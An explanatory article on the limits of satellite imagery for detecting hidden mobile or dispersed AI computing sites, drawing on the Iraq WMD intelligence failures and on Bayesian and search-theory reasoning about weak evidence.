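# Detecting hidden mobile and dispersed computing from satellite imagery

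## What is being looked for, and what can overhead sensors record?

Governments and researchers use satellite and aerial images, which can cover almost any place on Earth, to learn where AI computing takes place and how fast it grows. The largest data centers cover tens of football fields and are hard to miss once an analyst knows where to look. Small or movable installations are harder to identify. An image might show a metal shed on the edge of a town, with two trucks in the yard and a generator beside a row of shipping containers. The place may be a depot, a building site where the contractor keeps tools in the containers, or a computing site where the containers hold racks of AI chips that run day and night.

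No single object in a yard shows whether computing hardware is present. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide to reading such images, classifies a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it as a probable warehouse. Vehicles show little more than that staff are on site, and backup generators look like long pale containers. Beside xAI's Colossus, a very large data center in Memphis, the Federation found white units on an unpaved lot, probably mobile containers, and interpreted them as storage or construction gear. The containers therefore probably held no AI chips, even though the building next to them was full of them. Before the 2003 war, Western analysts misread ordinary traffic in comparable scenes in Iraq as weapons production.

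### Terms

Compute is computing capacity for training or running AI systems. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Supplying compute means running such hardware, which is separate from making the chips. Chipmaking needs a large fixed factory with clean rooms. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of data centers and of chip factories as separate methods. The shed in the example could house finished chips but not a chip factory.

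A mobile site is production equipment in a vehicle, trailer, container or vessel that can move. Dispersed sites are many small locations that together do the work of one large one. A project could combine them, with a few trailers in each of several towns, but the two are hard to detect for different reasons. A mobile site may have left before the next satellite passes. Dispersed sites stay where they are, but each may be too small to attract attention.

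Verification is the gathering of evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement. Wasil and colleagues want it to detect violations reliably, and before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. National technical means are a state's own remote sensors, mainly satellites, which it can use to observe another state without permission. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that under some of their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's nuclear weapons using only satellites and, presumably, spies. Wasil and colleagues also count whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as national technical means, but the older, narrower sense is the relevant one for imagery.

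Compute attracts this attention because it is a part of AI development that takes up space and draws power. Baker argues that international rules to address AI's security risks, including conflict escalation and large accidents, would need a way to catch violators quickly. He focuses on training that requires very large numbers of specialized chips, which he thinks is relatively tractable to check. Several researchers have proposed agreements with such rules. Imagery also has uses that need no treaty. The Federation of American Scientists recommends it for planning electricity supply, judging progress in less transparent countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and giving residents a check on what a company builds nearby.

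### Three kinds of sensor

An optical satellite is essentially a camera that records sunlight reflected from the ground in visible and near-infrared wavelengths. Its resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. *Imagery, remote-sensing and geographic information systems*, an account from UNMOVIC, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq for banned weapons, gives the commercial standard as 10 meters in 1991, 1 meter in 2000 and 0.6 meters a few years later. Vantor, an American operator, now sells images at 0.3 meters.

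A standard 40-foot shipping container measures about 12.2 by 2.4 meters. In an image with 30-centimeter resolution, it spans about 40 by 8 pixels, enough to tell it from a truck. At 3-meter resolution, it is a blur about four pixels long. The details that might distinguish a container of chips from a container of tools are even smaller. The Federation of American Scientists says, for example, that the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally become distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters. These optical cameras also need daylight and a clear sky, and they show only the outside of a building.

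Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat that surfaces give off, so they work at night, but thick cloud blocks them. According to NASA's *Thermal Infrared Sensor (TIRS)*, the thermal instrument on the Landsat satellites maps surface temperature at 100-meter resolution across a strip 185 kilometers wide. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu put into commercial service on June 29, 2026, records much finer detail. SatNews (2026) reports a resolution of 3.5 meters by day and night, and video clips of up to 60 seconds.

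A sensor averages everything inside a pixel, so a small site can be visible with 3.5-meter pixels but not with 100-meter ones. A container roof ten degrees Celsius warmer than its surroundings would fill about 0.3 percent of a 100-meter pixel and raise its reading by roughly 0.03 degrees. The same roof would fill about 70 percent of a 3.5-meter pixel aligned with it and raise the reading by about seven degrees. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, SatVu's first thermal satellite, which failed in December 2023, could distinguish differences of about two degrees. Its pixels grew to 6.8 meters at a viewing angle of 45 degrees, which would roughly halve the roof's effect on the reading.

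Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because chips produce a great deal of heat that is hard to mask. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws becomes heat. But a satellite measures the temperature of a roof, wall or cooler, which does not identify the machine producing the heat. A commercial laundry in the same shed would also be warm. Thermal images are most informative when the analyst already knows what a plant does and wants to know whether it is running. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 imaged activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. The site was already known to be a refinery. The account also comes from the seller, and one success does not establish an error rate. For data centers,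 the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send microwave pulses toward the ground at an angle and record the echoes, so they work through cloud and smoke and in darkness. The longer the beam stays on one spot, the finer the detail. ICEYE's *Gen5 SAR satellite* gives the resolution of the company's newest model as 16 centimeters for commercial customers and 11 for sovereign states. The echo depends on an object's shape, roughness and material, so metal containers and fences tend to stand out. Radar does not record color, lettering or heat, and its pulses do not pass through a metal roof. It is good at detecting change, and ICEYE says its satellites can return to the same viewing angle precisely enough to reveal small differences on the ground.

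### Why sharp images cover little ground

Every sensor trades detail against area. A camera has a limited number of detectors, and a satellite can send down only so much data, so finer pixels mean a narrower strip. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists a strip 13.2 kilometers wide for WorldView-4, which had 31-centimeter pixels and which Vantor retired in 2019, and 17.7 kilometers for WorldView-1, which has 50-centimeter pixels. Radar operators can choose between detail and area for each image. ESA's *About ICEYE* lists modes ranging from 5 by 5 kilometers at 1-meter resolution, through 30 by 50 kilometers at 3 meters, to 100 by 100 kilometers at just under 15 meters. These figures describe satellites older than Gen5.

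The trade-off between resolution and coverage also applies to whole fleets. Planet, another American operator, says it images the Earth's entire landmass every day, capturing up to 300 million square kilometers; NASA's *CSDA Vendor* page gives the stated resolution as 3 meters. Vantor claims a little over 3.5 million square kilometers a day at 30 centimeters. Because a 3-meter pixel covers a hundred times as much ground as a 30-centimeter one, both fleets collect between 30 and 40 trillion pixels a day. At Vantor's rate, imaging the world's land once (about 149 million square kilometers) would take six weeks, even with no clouds and no place photographed twice.

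| Sensor | Resolution | Ground covered | A 40-foot container spans | Night / cloud | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor, optical | 30 cm | 3.5 million sq km a day | 40 by 8 pixels | no / no | Vantor |
| Planet, optical | 3 m | all land, daily | 4 by 1 pixels | no / no | Planet, NASA |
| HotSat, thermal | 3.5 m | 3.5 by 4.5 km per scene (HotSat-1) | 3 or 4 pixels in a row | yes / no | SatNews, ESA |
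| Landsat, thermal | 100 m | strip 185 km wide | 0.3% of one pixel | yes / no | NASA |
| ICEYE Gen5, radar, sharpest commercial setting | 16 cm | 5 by 5 km per scene | 75 by 15 pixels | yes / yes | ICEYE |

### Revisits, orders and archives

A look is one usable image of one site at one time. The revisit interval is the time between successive chances to get one. Operators tend to quote their best case. Vantor advertises 15 revisits a day to the same location, but European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024) gives the figure as "up to 15 revisits per day in some locations". For ICEYE's radar fleet, ESA gives an average revisit interval of 20 hours at the equator. The two current Landsat satellites each return every 16 days, eight days apart, according to USGS's *Landsat 8-9 Operational Land Imager and Thermal Infrared Sensor*, and every image includes a layer that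 marks pixels where cloud may have obscured the view.

A satellite may pass over a site without getting a usable image, because it is serving another customer or because the site is under cloud. Most sharp images exist because somebody ordered them. Planet's *Our Constellations* describes a monitoring fleet that photographs nearly everything nearly every day at 3 meters, and "tasking" satellites, including SkySat at 50 centimeters, that take more detailed images on request. A monitoring fleet with pixels of about 1 meter is on the way but not yet in service.

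An analyst who suspects a site today can therefore order a new sharp image of it, but can see its past only in whatever images the archives hold. Archived images are cheaper and sometimes free. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. That is affordable for one suspect yard, but searching a large area costs far more. *Record-breaking resolution collected at the highest volumes*, from the radar operator Umbra, lists a price of $3,250 for a scene of 5 by 5 kilometers at 25-centimeter resolution. Covering 100,000 square kilometers once, roughly the area of Iceland, would take 4,000 such scenes and cost $13 million at list price. At 1-meter resolution, in scenes of 10 by 10 kilometers, the cost would be $1.5 million, but a container would span only about 12 by 2 pixels.

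### Four tasks

How much these limits matter depends on the task. Watching a known site is the easiest. UNMOVIC compared images of an Iraqi store site from May 2003 and February 2004 and saw that someone had dismantled the site in between. The nine-month gap did not matter because the demolition was still visible. Construction also leaves lasting changes, and the Federation of American Scientists considers tracking it the best use of optical imagery at data centers. Day-to-day operation is harder to follow because little changes on the outside once a building is complete. UNMOVIC also warned that revisit times limit monitoring over short periods.

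Recognizing what a site does from overhead requires a signature, which is a feature that the activity tends to produce and that can be observed from outside. A hyperscale data center usually has several, such as cooling equipment and rows of generators. Smaller data centers can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and may show none of these, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes. Taking more images doesn't help if a depot and a computer cluster look the same in each one. A different sensor, such as a thermal one, might distinguish them, because a depot would not usually stay warm through every night of a holiday week.

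Finding an unknown site also means searching a large area. Analysts can scan widely with coarse images and then order sharp ones of whatever stands out, but this works only if the target stands out in the coarse image. A container that is four pixels long won't stand out in a country that has many thousands of them. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even hyperscale data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic, and it regards automated detection as still mostly an idea.

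Tracking a moving target is harder still. After one hour, a truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometers, and a sharp radar scene covers only 25 square kilometers. Roads narrow the search, but other traffic adds vehicles to check. HotSat-2's longest clip would catch the truck for one kilometer. Wasil and colleagues suggest that satellites with sub-meter resolution could identify the movement of computing equipment, but the image would show only a truck, and analysts would need another source to learn what it carries. Much depends on how often a mobile site moves. A trailer that stands in one yard for six months is a fixed site for that time, and the analyst's task is to recognize it, then to find it again after it leaves.

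## How was routine traffic in Iraq read as weapons production?

Iraq is an unusually well-documented case of how analysts interpret trucks at suspect sites, because investigators later visited the sites, questioned people who had worked there and compared their answers with the images. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors worked in the country until the end of 1998 and returned on November 27, 2002. In between, the United States had no embassy in Iraq and relied on satellites, intercepted communications and people who had left the country.

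In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons and had begun making more. They also believed that it had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which the CIA released to the public, said that Iraq had both chemical and biological weapons.

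After a US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign of later production. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain the error. The commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Much of what is public about the satellite images comes from the report's chapter on Iraq, the *Case Study*.

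### The tanker trucks

The judgment that Iraq was making chemical weapons again rested mainly on images of trucks. From March 2002 until early 2003, satellites photographed trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots, an activity analysts called transshipment. At about 11 sites, analysts saw details they associated with chemical munitions, most importantly a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck. They also saw security that they linked to the Special Republican Guard, a force they believed protected weapons programs. They took leveled topsoil at one or more sites as a sign of concealment.

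The tanker was a modified Mitsubishi water truck. UN inspections and Iraqi statements in 1991 confirmed that Iraq had used it for decontamination, which means washing toxic chemicals off people and equipment. In the 1980s, such trucks escorted known chemical shipments from a weapons complex at Samarra to places such as Kirkuk airfield, from which Iraqi planes attacked Kurdistan with chemical weapons. Analysts therefore had good evidence that the tanker had often accompanied chemical weapons, but much less evidence that it rarely appeared without them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images for the US government, told the WMD Commission that it was never clear whether Iraq used all its Mitsubishi water trucks for decontamination. Ammunition depots also need water, at least for fighting fires.

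Analysts took the tankers as a sign of chemical munitions. Because the tankers appeared in so many shipments, the analysts reasoned that chemical munitions had already spread through the army's supply system. From this they inferred that the stockpile had grown within the past year, and therefore that production had restarted. In November 2002, the agencies acknowledged in a follow-up memorandum that they had not identified key production facilities.

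If the tankers were only carrying water, every later step in the reasoning failed. The WMD Commission criticized analysts for building one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward, which made the final judgment look far more certain than the evidence behind it. Analysts also used the images to support the Estimate's claim that Iraq had added much of its stockpile in the past year. The Estimate put the stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons based on other reasoning, including gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons and guesses about what its factories could make. Earlier assessments had put it at 10 to 100 tons.

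A more ordinary explanation was available at the time, which was that Iraq's large conventional army was moving ammunition because it expected an American attack. After September 11, 2001, US agencies had judged that Iraq was dispersing military units in case of US strikes, and the CIA had found no evidence that the munitions being moved then were chemical. On May 2, 2002, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, issued a paper whose title described the new truck movements as unusual logistical activities in preparation for an expected US-led campaign. Analysts came to suspect chemical munitions at about the same time, in late spring.

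Other evidence did little to show which of the two explanations was right. Some informants claimed that Iraq had resumed large-scale production, but the agencies rated none of their reports as highly reliable and only six as moderately reliable. One informant reported that a castor oil factory could make the nerve agent sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, but they kept the report and read it to mean that the plant could produce both poisons.

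After the invasion, the Survey Group examined in depth the two of the 11 sites with the strongest prewar signs of chemical shipments. According to the WMD Commission, it found no chemical munitions at either. One of them was Al-Musayyib, a barracks and ammunition depot south of Baghdad. In June 2004, NGA reviewed its images of Al-Musayyib again, using the inspection results and interviews with former commanders, and concluded that the trucks had been used for conventional maintenance and logistics. The leveled ground could also have been routine work, and one person who knew the site said that the guards were doing odd jobs around the depot and had nothing to do with the Special Republican Guard.

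The commanders might have had reasons to deny a chemical role, but the search of the site supported their denial. The main change since 2002 was in the information from the ground. Interviews suggested an innocent explanation for some of the remaining indicators, but the images could not confirm or refute it. NGA cautioned that imagery alone cannot prove or disprove a link to chemical weapons.

### More images, more trucks

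The agencies also thought that shipments had risen suddenly from March 2002. A water truck at a depot might mean nothing, but they took the rise as a sign that Iraq had started something new.

At the same time, the United States had changed how it used its satellites over Iraq. Until 2000, they mainly supported the no-fly zones, the areas in the north and south that American and British aircraft patrolled. In 2001 and 2002, after an internal study had recommended more attention to suspected weapons targets, the United States more than doubled its imaging of them. The largest change came in March 2002, when it expanded coverage of Baghdad and suspect sites, and analysts began to see the new transshipments that same month. More frequent imaging gives more chances to catch a passing truck, so the number of sightings can rise even if traffic stays the same.

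To judge whether a rise in traffic was meaningful, analysts therefore needed regular earlier images of the site for comparison. At a depot with few earlier images, a convoy that passed every Tuesday would look new the first time a satellite photographed it. Before 2002, nobody had linked the Al-Musayyib depot to chemical or biological weapons, so satellites had not covered it regularly. Analysts nevertheless assessed with confidence that Iraq had expanded activity there.

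Analysts made this mistake partly because not all of them knew that satellite coverage had changed. The WMD Commission blames poor communication between analysts and the people who directed the satellites. To correct for the change, an analyst would have needed a record of every satellite image of each site, including those that showed an empty road.

CIA weapons analysts objected in March 2005 that they had also seen activity fall in late 2002, although imaging remained heavy. This suggests that the traffic did vary, since sightings should not have fallen if they depended only on the number of images. But the later fall cannot show whether traffic rose in March 2002, because there is no baseline from before then. It also does not identify the cargo, since an army that had finished distributing its conventional ammunition could produce the same pattern of heavy traffic in spring followed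 by quieter months. The WMD Commission claims only that the apparent increase may have come, at least in part, from more frequent imaging.

### Powell's images and Blix's reply

On February 5, 2003, six weeks before the invasion, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the US government's evidence to the UN Security Council. He used satellite images to argue that Iraq was moving banned weapons away from inspectors (Powell 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*). He warned that such images were hard for the average person to interpret, himself included, and said he would explain how specialists interpreted them.

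Powell's most detailed example was Taji, one of about 65 ammunition facilities in Iraq. An image showed 15 bunkers, and he said that four of them held chemical munitions. He pointed to a small security building and a decontamination truck beside one bunker, and said the building contained special guards and equipment for detecting leaks. A second image, from December 22, 2002, showed two of the bunkers after the truck and nearby tents had gone, with UN vehicles arriving elsewhere in the picture. Powell concluded that Iraq had cleaned up the bunkers, and he suspected that someone had warned it of the inspection.

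The information about leak detectors inside the building must have come from another source or from experience with older sites, not from the image. The missing truck was weaker evidence than it seemed. Powell had just explained that the truck moved among the four bunkers as people worked in them, so it would be absent from two of them much of the time, whether or not inspectors were coming. The tents are harder to explain this way, although a work crew might also take its tents down when it finishes. Iraq also had no way to look innocent, since Powell took the truck's presence as a sign of chemical weapons and its absence as a sign that Iraq had removed them.

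Nine days later, the head of UNMOVIC, Blix (2003), responded in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*. He commented on one case his inspectors knew, involving supposed decontamination trucks at a munitions depot. He noted that Iraq had declared the site and would certainly have expected a visit. The two images were taken several weeks apart. He said the movement of munitions could "just as easily have been a routine activity" as the removal of banned weapons before an inspection.

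The gap between the images mattered because a working depot can receive and ship ammunition many times in several weeks. Two images can show that something changed, but not whether it changed the night before the inspectors came or a month earlier. Blix also had evidence from the ground. Intelligence had led inspectors to some sites where they found conventional munitions but no banned items, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary arms around the country. By then UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections at over 300 sites, and had never seen convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance that inspectors were coming.

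He did not claim that Iraq had no chemical weapons. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and he said this agent might or might not exist. He objected that the images fitted both explanations about equally well.

### Which depot did Blix mean?

Blix did not name the depot, but the details point to Taji. Press reports have identified it as Al-Musayyib, which Powell also showed to the Council (the transcript spells it "al-Moussaid"). The confusion is understandable because both sites had ammunition and a supposed decontamination truck.

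| | Blix's description | Taji, in Powell's speech | Al-Musayyib, in Powell's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of site | Declared munitions depot | Ammunition facility | Part of a chemical complex, used as a transfer point |
| Suspicious vehicle | Trucks said to be for decontamination | Decontamination truck | Decontamination truck with cargo vehicles |
| Dates of the two images | Several weeks apart | First undated; second December 22, 2002 | May 2002 and July 2002 |
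| Link to inspections | Possible removal before an imminent inspection | UN vehicles arriving in the second image | None mentioned; inspections resumed four months later |

The link to inspections is the strongest clue to which site it was. Iraq could not have been clearing Al-Musayyib for an imminent inspection in the summer of 2002, when no UN inspectors were in the country and the Security Council had not yet passed the resolution that brought them back. The interval between the images is weaker evidence, because someone might describe the two months at Al-Musayyib as several weeks. If the site was Taji, the first image was taken some weeks before December 22.

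Iraq's government also understood the remark this way. In *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*, Sabri (2003) quoted it in reply to the accusation about Taji. As Iraq's foreign minister, he had an interest in the dispute but little to gain from naming the wrong depot. He separately discussed a missile facility at Al-Musayyib, which may have added to the confusion over names.

Powell said that a May 2002 image of Al-Musayyib showed cargo vehicles with a decontamination truck, and that by July someone had bulldozed the whole area and removed the topsoil. He stressed that he was not relying on the photograph alone, and said a human source had confirmed that chemical weapons moved through the site at that time. In 2004, NGA reassessed these images, among others, as showing ordinary maintenance and logistics. The source's report was also wrong, so it could not settle what the ambiguous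 picture showed.

Powell had better evidence of unusual traffic at other sites. On November 25, 2002, two days before inspections resumed, a truck caravan appeared at a site he linked to biological weapons. The United States monitored that site regularly and almost never saw such a caravan there, so it had a baseline of normal traffic, which it lacked at Al-Musayyib. The same day, five large cargo trucks and a truck-mounted crane arrived at a missile facility. Powell said analysts had seen this kind of "house cleaning" at close to 30 sites.

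A baseline can show that a visit is unusual, but it cannot identify the load. Powell acknowledged that the United States did not know precisely what Iraq was moving. Some of what it moved at the missile sites might have been of real interest to inspectors. The WMD Commission says the agencies were right that Iraq had deployed missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. Iraq had declared one such type, the Al Samoud 2, to UNMOVIC. But Sabri said that workers at the Al-Musayyib missile facility were refurbishing an old type with a permitted range of 70 kilometers, and that inspectors had seen this work.

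### The mobile laboratories

Iraq had no mobile biological weapons factories for satellites to photograph. Powell showed the Council drawings of such factories based on informants' accounts. He said that Iraq had at least seven, on trucks and rail cars, and that the road versions used perhaps 18 trucks. He asked his audience to imagine finding 18 trucks among the thousands that traveled Iraq's roads every day. He was right that the search would be difficult, but that difficulty also made it easy to keep believing in the factories when nobody found one.

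Almost all the information came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad, whom US intelligence code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to give the United States direct access to him. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 and did not try to establish whether he was truthful. He said that Iraq had turned to mobile production to evade inspectors, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

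Satellite images seemed at first to support him. A CIA memorandum from December 2002 listed, among the reasons to believe him, technical intelligence showing that facilities he described existed and had the layout he gave. A CIA officer objected that this showed only that he had been to them. She was right, because a liar who knew the area could describe the buildings as accurately as an honest witness. A later CIA message noted that some of the locations might not even have been restricted.

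The images contradicted the important part of his story where it could be checked against them. He had described a site at Djerf al-Nadaf, southeast of Baghdad, as a key base for the mobile factories, with trailers driving in and out along a particular route. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services noted that images of the site showed a wall across that route. The wall was about six feet high and would have blocked any trailer.

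Analysts set the wall aside because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, which they found plausible. They also speculated that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive American satellites. This was possible, since Iraq had hidden a large nuclear program before 1991 and admitted only in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons in quantity. But the idea needed its own evidence, such as dated images in which the wall was missing. Analysts gave the wall less weight than the tankers, although it was the clearest imagery evidence in the whole affair because, unlike a water truck, a wall stays in place and can affect traffic in only a few ways.

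Analysts also took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Another informant said that Iraq was filling biological warheads at a transportable facility near Baghdad. When images of the reported site did not show the facility, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding the activity from satellites. In a memorandum for a senior official, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile units were well hidden. The WMD Commission observes that analysts never seem to have considered that the searches failed because there was nothing to find.

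The story also affected how analysts judged the tankers. Some chemical weapons analysts had doubts about Iraq's stockpile, but the reports of a hidden mobile biological program pushed them toward believing in a hidden chemical one. A former CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological weapons. The two judgments seemed to reinforce each other, although the biological one depended on a man whom no American had properly questioned.

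UNMOVIC wanted to observe Iraq from the air more often. Blix told the Council on February 14 that his staff would look at ways to survey movements on the ground, particularly by trucks, because of persistent reports about mobile laboratories. American U-2 surveillance aircraft were to begin flights for UNMOVIC the following week, and France and Germany had offered aircraft and drones. The war began about a month later. Sabri claimed that inspectors had already stepped up their checks of trucks and found nothing to support the allegation.

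In April and May 2003, coalition forces found two trailers that seemed to match Curveball's description. He looked at photographs of them and picked out components similar to those he had described. In a joint paper that May, the CIA and DIA called the trailers probable mobile plants for biological agents and treated them as evidence that Iraq had been hiding a program. By summer, at least one CIA analyst who had gone to Iraq had come to doubt this, as had some people at the DIA and in the State Department's intelligence bureau.

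The WMD Commission reports that the Survey Group eventually concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built only to generate hydrogen, which armies use to fill weather balloons, and that they could not have been part of any biological weapons program. The group also found no evidence that Iraq possessed or was developing production systems on road vehicles or railway wagons. The early mistake shows how hard such equipment is to recognize even from the inside. A plant for growing bacteria needs tanks, pumps and compressors, but so do many other kinds of plant, and analysts who had spent three years reading Curveball's descriptions expected the trailers to be for growing bacteria.

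Curveball's own history also contradicted his account. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began there. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq during the 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 about the satellite images of Djerf al-Nadaf, he could not or would not explain the wall. The CIA formally declared his reporting a fabrication in May 2004, three years after foreign services had pointed out the wall.

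### Did the weapons leave before the invasion?

In October 2003, before the investigations were complete, the New York Times reported that James Clapper had defended the view that Iraq had possessed the weapons. Clapper ran the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which became NGA the following month. He cited satellite images of heavy traffic from Iraq into Syria just before the invasion, and said his personal assessment was that material from Iraq's weapons programs had "unquestionably" left the country.

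His argument could in principle explain why searchers had found no stockpile. But it relied on inferring cargo from traffic, which had already failed at the depots. Heavy traffic is to be expected just before an invasion, as people flee and officials and traders move money and goods to safety. Images of a busy border crossing would look much the same whether the vehicles carried weapons, refugees or valuables.

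The later findings also indicate that there was little for the trucks to carry. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. The fate of hundreds of chemical munitions from before 1991 remained uncertain, so someone could have driven a few old shells across the border. That would not support the prewar claim that Iraq had restarted production and added much of its stockpile within a year. New production on that scale would have involved factories and workers, and trucks could not have carried all of those away in the weeks before the war.

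Investigators looked for such traces. They interviewed 30 of about 60 leading Iraqi chemical weapons scientists, and all denied having worked on such weapons since 1990. The scientists might have lied, but the condition of Iraq's industry supported their denials. The Survey Group found a nationwide chlorine shortage and corroded plants, although the agencies had suspected that Iraq was expanding chlorine production for weapons. In June 2004, less than eight months after Clapper's remarks, his agency withdrew the interpretation of the traffic at Al-Musayyib as chemical weapons activity.

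A narrower defense of the imagery analysts is stronger, because they had correctly reported trucks at depots, including tankers of a type that Iraq had once used with chemical weapons. The claim about production came mainly from the CIA's chemical weapons analysts, who inferred it from those sightings, often without knowing how much the satellite coverage had changed.

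## How much can be inferred from a few images?

A few formulas show how much a sighting, such as a tanker at an Iraqi depot, should change a suspicion, how easily a search can miss an activity, and how much evidence a search provides when it finds nothing. The figures in the examples about yards and trucks are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### Weighing one sighting

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a yard hosts secret production. A new image shows a tanker truck. If production is under way, the chance that an image shows such a truck is 0.8. If the yard does only routine work, the chance is 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, which is 2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

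odds after the sighting = odds before the sighting × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10 percent equals odds of 1 to 9. The sighting doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18 percent. Although the truck is a normal sight at a production site, the yard is still much more likely to have an innocent use.

The result depends as much on how often such a truck appears in images of routine yards (0.4) as on how often it appears in images of production sites (0.8). If the rate for routine yards were 0.2, the ratio would be 4 and the suspicion would rise from 10 to 31 percent. If it were 0.8, the ratio would be 1 and the suspicion would stay at 10 percent. An analyst who knows only that production sites usually have tankers cannot tell which case applies. The evidence about Iraq's tankers did not establish how often they appeared at routine sites.

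Heuer (1999) made the same point almost without formulas in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is sick but learns little about the illness. He calls evidence diagnostic if it changes the relative likelihood of the competing explanations. He says analysts usually pick a favorite explanation and check whether the evidence fits it, so they miss that most of the evidence fits the other explanations too. He recommends a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each explanation. To be more exact, the analyst can estimate how probable the item would be if each explanation were true, which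 gives numbers like the 0.8 and 0.4 above.

Heuer also advises analysts to try to disprove explanations, because one item that conflicts with an explanation can outweigh many that agree with it. Suppose a late-winter image shows deep, unmarked snow across the yard's only entrance. The chance of this might be 1 percent at a working production site and 20 percent at a routine yard. That ratio of 1/20 lowers the odds of a production site from 2:9 to 1:90, or from a probability of 18 percent to about 1 percent. Offsetting this image would take more than four independent truck sightings.

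This arithmetic doesn't help if the table omits the true explanation. For example, an army dispersing ammunition before a war is engaged in neither secret production nor routine work, but tankers might appear in 80 percent of the images. Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities and suggests that analysts work as a group to list them before judging any. He also advises keeping deception on the list until a systematic search has found no sign of it, since good deception leaves little obvious evidence.

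### Seeing the same truck again

If ten images of the yard each show a tanker, an analyst can multiply the odds by 2 for each image only when the sightings are independent. This means that, under either explanation, one sighting makes the next no more or less likely. With independent sightings, the combined ratio would be 1,024, and a suspicion of 10 percent would become 99 percent.

A truck that belongs to the yard does not meet this condition. Suppose that 80 percent of production yards and 40 percent of routine yards have a tanker, and that it is always parked in the open. The first image shows that this yard has one, which gives a ratio of 2. The other nine images would then show the tanker under either explanation, so each has a ratio of 1. After ten sightings the suspicion is 18 percent, the same as after the first.

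Most cases lie between these extremes, because trucks come and go. The analyst has to estimate how probable each new image is under each explanation, given the earlier images. If a tanker arrives only when covered cargo trucks do, that pattern might add some evidence beyond the first sighting. Different signs can also share a cause. A tanker, extra guards and freshly graded soil may all come from one delivery of ordinary ammunition, and an analyst who multiplies a separate likelihood ratio for each sign counts that delivery three times.

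### The chance of missing an activity

An analyst with only a few images can also miss real activity. The mathematics of this problem comes from the Second World War, when a US Navy research group looked for efficient ways to find enemy submarines. *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases* (Koopman, 1956) divides a search into three parts: the positions and movements of searcher and target, the performance of the instrument as it passes the target, and the overall chance of contact.

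Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, derives the basic formula by considering a person scanning an area by eye. If each glimpse has a chance g of revealing the target, the chance that n independent glimpses all miss it is (1 − g)^n, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − g)^n.

For a satellite, two things have to go right. The activity must be visible at the moment of the image, and the chance of that is the duty cycle d, the share of time during which the activity is visible at the site. The image must also be usable and the analyst must recognize what it shows; call the chance of that q. The detection probability after n independent attempts is then

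1 − (1 − qd)^n

Suppose trucks are visible at a site 10 percent of the time, so d = 0.1. If three-quarters of attempts give a clear image and analysts recognize the activity in 80 percent of clear images that contain it, then q = 0.6. Each attempt therefore has a 6 percent chance of detecting the activity.

| Attempts | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 24 | 77% |
| 60 | 98% |

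The first 12 attempts raise the probability of detection by 52 percentage points, and the next 12 by only 25. Morse calls such diminishing returns a basic property of all search. With one attempt a month, a year of imaging would succeed only about half the time. Reaching a 95 percent probability of detection would take 49 attempts, or about four years. Weekly attempts would reach it within a year.

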